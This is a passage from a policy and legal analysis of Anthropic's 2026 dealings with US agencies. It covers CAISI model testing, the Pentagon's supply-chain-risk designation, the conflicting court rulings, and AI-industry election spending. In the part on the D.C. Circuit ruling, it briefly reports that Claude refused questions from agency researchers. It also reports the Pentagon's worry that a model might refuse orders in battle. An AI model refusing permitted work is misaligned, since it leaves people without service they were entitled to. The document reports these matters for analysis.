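"Investment" therefore seems the most accurate description. The companies gave up revenue at first, hoping to gain lasting customers, as software firms do in private markets. This will be less of a problem for the government if agencies keep more than one supplier and get future prices in writing while they can still leave.

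### Customers as advocates

Agency staff who are satisfied with a company's product can argue for it in a way that a hired lobbyist can't, by telling their superiors that the agency needs it for its work. If something prevents the agency from using the product, its leaders can raise the problem with the White House or lawyers. Lobbying reports don't include this advocacy because nobody pays these officials to speak for the supplier.

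Trump's February order put this kind of support to the test, and Claude still had customers afterwards:

- The Energy Department first bought Claude in 2024. Its top IT official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*.
- The FCC began a pilot on 23 February and cancelled it on 11 March. It signed new orders in May and July, and Poulson, in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, reports that the July order ran for 85 days.
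- The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos for cyber attacks. Poulson cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help.

The NSA case is the strangest because the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a security risk at the time. Judge Rita Lin cited the government's use of Mythos in August when she found that its stated security concerns about the company were not sincere. The NSA's apparent need for the model helped Anthropic in court.

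Some evidence also points to active support. In April, an administration official told Axios that "every agency except War" wanted to use Anthropic. Before the talks failed, a Defense official had said they were continuing only because "these guys are that good". Both remarks are anonymous, but they suggest the product's quality kept officials interested in a company some of them disliked.

This support did not stop the ban. Civilian agencies could return because a judge blocked Trump's order in March, not because their staff had persuaded him to withdraw it. User demand probably matters more once the legal obstacle is gone. Anthropic says weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, but Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* points out that nobody has independently verified this figure.

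Habit does not explain all of the demand, since some agencies asked for Mythos before they had ever used it. Energy and HHS wanted to be able to buy Claude, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they took Anthropic's side on military AI or backed its proposals for regulation.

### What government testers receive

CAISI, the main federal tester of frontier models, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but Meta was not among the companies named.

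The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body within the Commerce Department, describes the arrangement in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers let CAISI examine models before and after release. They often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

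The announcement mentions no power to stop a release. It says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the company to decide what to do about a bad result. A developer still has reasons to listen, because testers with access to classified information may notice dangers that its own staff would miss, and ignoring their warning would look terrible if something later went wrong.

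Much less is public about the results. NIST gave the number of evaluations but no findings. CAISI's predecessor was more open in late 2024, when it and its British counterpart published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Even less is public about the testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or the starting date. The White House had still not published the document by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

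The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement and has no legal power to block a release. Harris and Cho cite its December 2025 report, which found that safeguards were improving but that every system tested had vulnerabilities. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both cover cooperation with the institute and possible uses of the companies' models in public services, so Britain discusses buying and testing with each company under the same document.

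Testing and purchasing also overlap in the United States. CAISI has worked with GSA on ways to evaluate AI systems, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). This could help agencies choose products based on evidence rather than a $1 price. It also gives developers a commercial interest in how CAISI measures their models.

Staffing is a related problem because people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked for the companies that build them. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become CAISI's director, but held the job for only four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Giving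 up the equity had removed his financial conflict of interest, so officials presumably objected to his past work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

### One department with three roles

The Commerce Department tests models through CAISI, controls their export through the Bureau of Industry and Security, and promotes American AI abroad. Lutnick oversees all three activities, and each can interfere with the others.

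A department that promotes a product has a reason to test it leniently. But developers worry that if CAISI finds a dangerous ability in a model without safeguards, export officials in the same department might use the finding to restrict the model. NIST's announcement does not describe any barrier between testers and export officials. A company that fears this could withhold its most revealing models or share them later, and the government would then learn less.

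The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models provide some evidence on both worries. Commerce's interest in promoting American AI did not stop it from cutting off foreign users. As far as public accounts show, a warning from Amazon set off the controls, not a CAISI finding. But CAISI then helped judge Anthropic's repairs, so a tester with no formal power over releases had a say in whether the company could sell a product. Other developers may now find it harder to refuse a test that is officially voluntary.

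Having the roles so close together helped, because Commerce had its own specialists to check the repairs. It lifted the controls after 18 days. Officials who had to rely on the company's word might have kept the controls longer or lifted them too soon.

Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and in 1974 it gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Moving CAISI out of Commerce would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but developers would still worry because export officials could ask another agency for the results. The testing agreements would have to specify who may see the results and what they may use them for. CAISI could also publish a summary after each release, so outsiders could compare its findings with the department's decisions.

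Any such protection would be fragile while CAISI has no permanent basis in law. Tom's Hardware reported in May that lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one but had passed none. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November the administration had again renamed CAISI, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

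## When agencies disagree about one company: Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department

In the first week of September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the company was still a supply-chain risk. Each accurately described his own department's position. The disagreement began with a contract negotiation in late 2025, which led to two designations, two lawsuits and two conflicting court rulings.

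Much of the evidence comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin's order quotes emails, memos and accounts of meetings that no lobbying report would have disclosed.

### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the military version allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon raised no security concern about them at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

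In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough for work in which a mistake could kill people. A more reliable model might resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, but his objection to mass surveillance would remain until the law changed.

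In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language. Exempting Anthropic would then have required an exception to department policy, which probably left Michael less room to compromise. He and Amodei still exchanged draft contract terms by email, and Lin describes their private negotiations as consistently respectful.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's undisputed account, he said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he didn't want any supplier to have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every agency. Or he might force it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production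 Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

Amodei announced on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. In a Truth Social post the next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order such a ban.

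The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The relevant risk is that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The secretary must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

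The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader because, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, one there and one before Lin in San Francisco, where it also challenged the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted.

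The early rulings differed. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. As a result, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still serve other agencies, MeriTalk explained. Defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

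### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions even without that speech.

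Lin found direct evidence of motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin rejected this because the limits had caused no security concern for two years. The government's lawyers had also said they feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

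She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which is about covert sabotage, because the company had stated its position openly. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but nobody disputed the company's evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it.

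The Pentagon had skipped required steps too. The record contained no evidence that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

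### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that there was "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. The majority also resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

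The case depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority gave the word a neutral meaning that covers ordinary control of a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". By this definition, a developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks can be a supply-chain risk even if it intends no harm.

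The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and given them little weight. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked quickly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

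| Issue | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | To punish it for public criticism | It refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Could notice wait until after the decision? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes, because Anthropic could contest the decision afterwards |
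| Did the skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No, because they would not have changed the decision |
| Result | Permanent block on the section 3252 designation and the posted orders | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The two interpretations of the statutes are compatible. Steptoe notes that the majority did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic lacked one. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent. The text gives her some support, because the phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general phrase in line with the specific words before it.

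The findings about speech are harder to reconcile. Lin judged the social media posts and the section 3252 designation together, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA designation, but both cases rest on the same facts and record, according to Mondaq. Hegseth's ultimatum best supports the majority's view, since he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed and set no condition on its public statements. The best evidence for Lin's view is Michael's memo, which gives the company's conduct in the press as a reason. Officials probably had both motives. Anthropic's refusal alone might have led to a narrow exclusion from Pentagon contracts, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing any business with the company.

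### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says the ruling conflicts with the circuit's precedents on due process. Lin had cited one of them, an August decision that the government had to notify Hesai Technology before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

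The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for this prediction, since full appeals courts rehear very few cases. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision, and neither side had announced a settlement.

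The exclusion is only partly in effect. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. Mondaq adds that contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Many may remove it anyway. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

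### Litigation as a track

A lawsuit is a separate track, with its own people and rules. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists at least seven lawyers from WilmerHale. Unlike an official, who can ignore a phone call, a court has to rule on a properly filed claim. The government also had to hand over the record behind its decision, which is how the public learnt about Michael's memo.

In return, Anthropic lost control over the outcome and over who could read its emails. If it had not sued over FASCSA, the Pentagon would not have a published appeals court opinion that it can use against other contractors.

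This gave other companies a reason to join in. Trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Trade groups told Lin that the government's actions had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and 38 employees of major AI companies warned her that the actions would discourage debate about AI's dangers. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

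### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument is strongest without any suggestion of sabotage. Officers planning an operation need to know their software will do what they ask. Anthropic trains Claude to follow values that the company chooses, and nobody can fully inspect the result. At a hearing in May, Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If Claude refused an order during a battle, people could die, and earlier tests might not reveal the problem. Anthropic itself had said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

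There is also a democratic argument for letting politicians decide what the military may do, because voters can remove them but not a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". A commander under attack could hardly wait for a company's permission, yet Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called in real time to ask.

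It would also not be enough for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, because its contractors could still build the model into their own products. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He said that if those companies could not use Claude for their work, Anthropic was a risk to the supply chain. Lin had noted that Michael's March memo did not mention subcontractors as a reason, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with them.

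In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin underestimated the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons and command systems, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI, which accepted "all lawful purposes", may have more technical control over its deployed model than Anthropic does, because it runs the safety software itself.

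### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objects that the government did much more than choose a different product. The company does not claim a right to military contracts. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and he said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Suppliers routinely set terms, and a customer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. But if refusing a term can get a supplier designated a security risk, the Pentagon can use that threat to impose almost any term on any contractor.

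The government's behaviour also makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. In a single meeting, Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a danger and to force it to supply Claude. Michael called the company an "unacceptable" threat in his memo and told it two days later that a deal was close. According to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The six-month phase-out may explain that use, but officials who expected sabotage would presumably have wanted a faster one.

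Anthropic estimated that the designation and the related orders, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

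In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and said officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The government later cited the memo in court, but the article was dated the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it cannot have been a reason for his decision.

Anthropic's position is weaker on who should set the limits. Its concern about surveillance may be justified, but a contract term applies to only one supplier, while Congress can change the law for all of them. The Pentagon could reasonably refuse to let each AI company add its own rules to the law, which would justify replacing Anthropic but not treating it as a potential saboteur.

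### How Mythos became evidence

While the Pentagon defended its designation in court, other parts of the government wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and Amodei discussed it at the White House in April. Lin cited this cooperation alongside Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's "very close" email. She thought officials who believed Anthropic might poison its software would not discuss using its newest model for sensitive work, and the government offered no evidence to explain why they did.

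Michael had suggested an explanation outside court, telling CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities. An agency could sensibly use a model to check its software while keeping it out of weapons. But this explanation of what Claude and Mythos are suitable for doesn't address section 3252, which is about an adversary who cannot be trusted. Officials who let Anthropic help secure their networks must have trusted it to some extent.

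Lin based her finding of retaliation on what Hegseth, Trump and Michael wrote, not on Mythos. She brought up Mythos in a second analysis, to show that Anthropic would also win under a legal test more favourable to the government. The Mythos evidence was less relevant to the D.C. Circuit's question, because civilian agencies can like a model that is unsuitable for military operations.

A judge has cited some agencies' cooperation with a company to cast doubt on another agency's security concerns about it, which could make agencies more cautious. Government lawyers now have a reason to keep officials away from companies that are suing the government, though no public evidence shows that they have done so.

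### "We trust Anthropic"

The Commerce Department had not always supported Anthropic. Some of its offices removed the company's products in early March to comply with Trump's order, and the department was a defendant in Lin's court. In June it imposed the export controls. But in an interview Axios published on 2 September, the day he shared a stage with Tom Brown, Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." Curi reports that he also said, "They're back on the right side."

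Michael replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Lin had struck down the section 3252 designation a week earlier, so Michael could rely only on the FASCSA designation, which the D.C. Circuit had not yet upheld.

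Lutnick and Michael could both be right because their departments had asked Anthropic for different things. Commerce wanted better safeguards and closer cooperation with government testers, and Anthropic agreed. The Pentagon wanted a contract term that Anthropic still refused, and sending Brown to negotiate would probably not have changed that.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, CNBC asked Michael whether he still considered the company a risk. "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War," he replied, adding that a federal appeals court had confirmed it. The court, the D.C. Circuit, had ruled more narrowly that Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable under FASCSA. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said, "Not for sort of war activities," which does not rule out other uses.

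Michael also described the dispute differently from before. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, while Lin's order describes a disagreement only over mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. He may have meant the company's standard terms, or a broader interpretation of the military ones. But if Anthropic's February offer was still open, he overstated the gap between the two sides.

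The interview annoyed at least one Trump ally. Steve Bannon, the president's former strategist, said the administration had to "tighten up" its messaging because Anthropic's shares were falling. The shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and were at around $87 before the market opened on the second. Freedom Bunker gives no evidence that Michael's remarks caused the fall.

### What friendly relations achieved

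Good relations with other departments helped Anthropic mostly in matters those departments controlled. Lutnick could lift the export controls, but civilian agencies could buy Claude again only because Lin had blocked Trump's order. In the Pentagon dispute, the company's allies supplied useful evidence for one of its two court cases, but they did not get Hegseth to withdraw either designation.

Because the Justice Department represents the government as a whole, it continued to defend Hegseth and argue that Anthropic was a security risk even after Lutnick had said he trusted the company. Trump could end the disagreement by telling Hegseth to withdraw the FASCSA designation, but he ordered the original ban himself and has not publicly reversed it. The full D.C. Circuit could also strike down the designation, but it could not make the Pentagon buy Claude.

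## Election spending by companies, executives and investors

Congress could settle much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Americans elected a new Congress in November 2026. Two rival networks with money from the AI industry tried to influence the result. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state AI laws, while Public First wants stricter safeguards. Press reports often treat them as stand-ins for OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, but the donor and spending reports that political committees file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) only partly support this.

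### Company PACs, super PACs and nonprofits

A US company may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from employees and gives to candidates. Anthropic formed one called AnthroPAC in April 2026. Employees can each give it up to $5,000 a year, and it will support candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

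A super PAC can accept unlimited donations from companies and individuals. It can't give to candidates or coordinate with them, so it mostly buys its own advertising. It must name its donors and quickly report large purchases. On 24 April, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026), a super PAC in the Public First network, reported spending $75,720 two days earlier on an online advertisement supporting Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio. The form has a box for whether the money supports or opposes the candidate, while lobbying reports have no similar box for positions on bills.

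Nonprofits under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can campaign on issues and give to super PACs without naming their donors. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, including about $15.4 million from a nonprofit called Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The filings don't show who gave the nonprofit that money.

Public First Action is the parent of three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC works on Democratic races, Defending Our Values PAC works on Republican ones, and the third, Public First, passes money to the other two. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, lead the network.

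Leading the Future has a similar structure. Its lead super PAC funds Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, according to *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's Citation Needed tracker. A fourth committee, Building the Future, joined in October to support candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method of raising a huge fund to defeat hostile candidates and help friendly ones in both parties.

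### Who gave what

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions for 2025. Half came from a management company of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. OpenAI itself gave nothing, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Status |
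|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $50 million | Leading the Future | Paid in August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future | Paid in September 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future | Pledged but withdrawn |
| Greg Brockman | $25 million | MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC | Paid in the second half of 2025 |
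| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action | Announced in February and July 2026; not for elections |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First super PAC | Paid in May 2026 |
| Five other Anthropic employees | $2.15 million | Public First super PAC | Paid in June 2026 |

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that Anthropic's staff gave more than 90 per cent of the money the super PAC raised between April and June. One employee of Google DeepMind and one of OpenAI also gave.

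Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a press report that Rep. Lieu's office reposted, but its lead super PAC reported taking in $50.3 million by then, including interest. Pledges probably explain some of the difference, such as the $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz paid in February 2026. The group's nonprofit may account for more, but its income is not public.

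In September 2026, the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had backed out of giving their second $25 million to the super PAC, which Brockman said had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Employees had warned that his political role was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive colleagues to Anthropic, according to a Semafor report on leaked staff messages relayed by Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ* (2026).

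Anthropic supplied at most about 40 per cent of Public First Action's money, less than some reports suggest. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says the company supplied half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised. But Public First Action announced that total on 30 June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million three weeks later, which brought the total to at least $100 million.

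Meta seems to have set aside more company money than Anthropic but spent very little of it. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous website, lists $65 million in two dormant Meta committees and $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees. These figures need confirmation from the filings.

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent far more than either network. The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts his total at more than $445 million, citing FEC filings, while The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Humiliated as $500M Midterm Gamble Backfires* gives $474 million, citing the New York Times. He spent over $200 million of it on the Texas Senate race, which his candidate lost. His spending supported Republicans generally, so counting it as xAI's spending on AI policy would be misleading.

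### The results and the win rates

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85 per cent) won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 per cent) won.

Outsiders can trace only part of that spending to candidates. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million that Leading the Future's committees spent for or against congressional candidates. The rest of the $54 million may have gone to state races, running costs and issue advertising. By late October, Citation Needed's *Public First* had counted $23.3 million in spending by the rival network. Much of the $63 million therefore probably paid for the nonprofit's own work, which is harder to check.

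The win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. For example, a group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 25 per cent chance should expect about 41 winners even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He published it five days before the vote, so it excludes any later spending. The other 95 per cent did not all go to certain winners, because the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly ones where the outcome was in doubt. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary is often the only real contest.

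Leading the Future thought primaries were a better investment because it could make a candidate known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch. The network then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money does little to change the result but the winner may still be grateful for it. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED.

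Public First's lower rate has a similar problem. By Citation Needed's count, over half of its candidate spending went to one primary that it lost. It also spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, a Republican in a close Florida race. He lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in the primaries. A national swing to the Democrats could explain that result at least as well as voters' views on AI.

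Candidates who win with a donor's help do not always support the donor's policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary was the main contest. By 19 February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

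By the June vote, Leading the Future had spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending for him vary more. Transformer's tracker lists $15.03 million, close to the $15 million in most press reports, but Citation Needed lists $13.2 million. Sledge gives $21.3 million for both sides together, which fits the lower figure. The trackers may have handled late or amended reports differently.

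Bores lost even though Public First outspent its rival by any of these counts. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future helped defeat one author of a state AI law, but voters did not choose an opponent of AI regulation instead.

The campaign may still have frightened other legislators. Sacha Haworth, head of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of regulating AI. But the campaign also helped the other side raise money. Public First Action collected $20 million in the ten days before 30 June, and its organisers attributed this to anger at spending against candidates like Bores. Two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California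 and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats in November with Public First's help.

### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator whom Trump had picked to run, than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. Graham won 46.5 per cent of the vote in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

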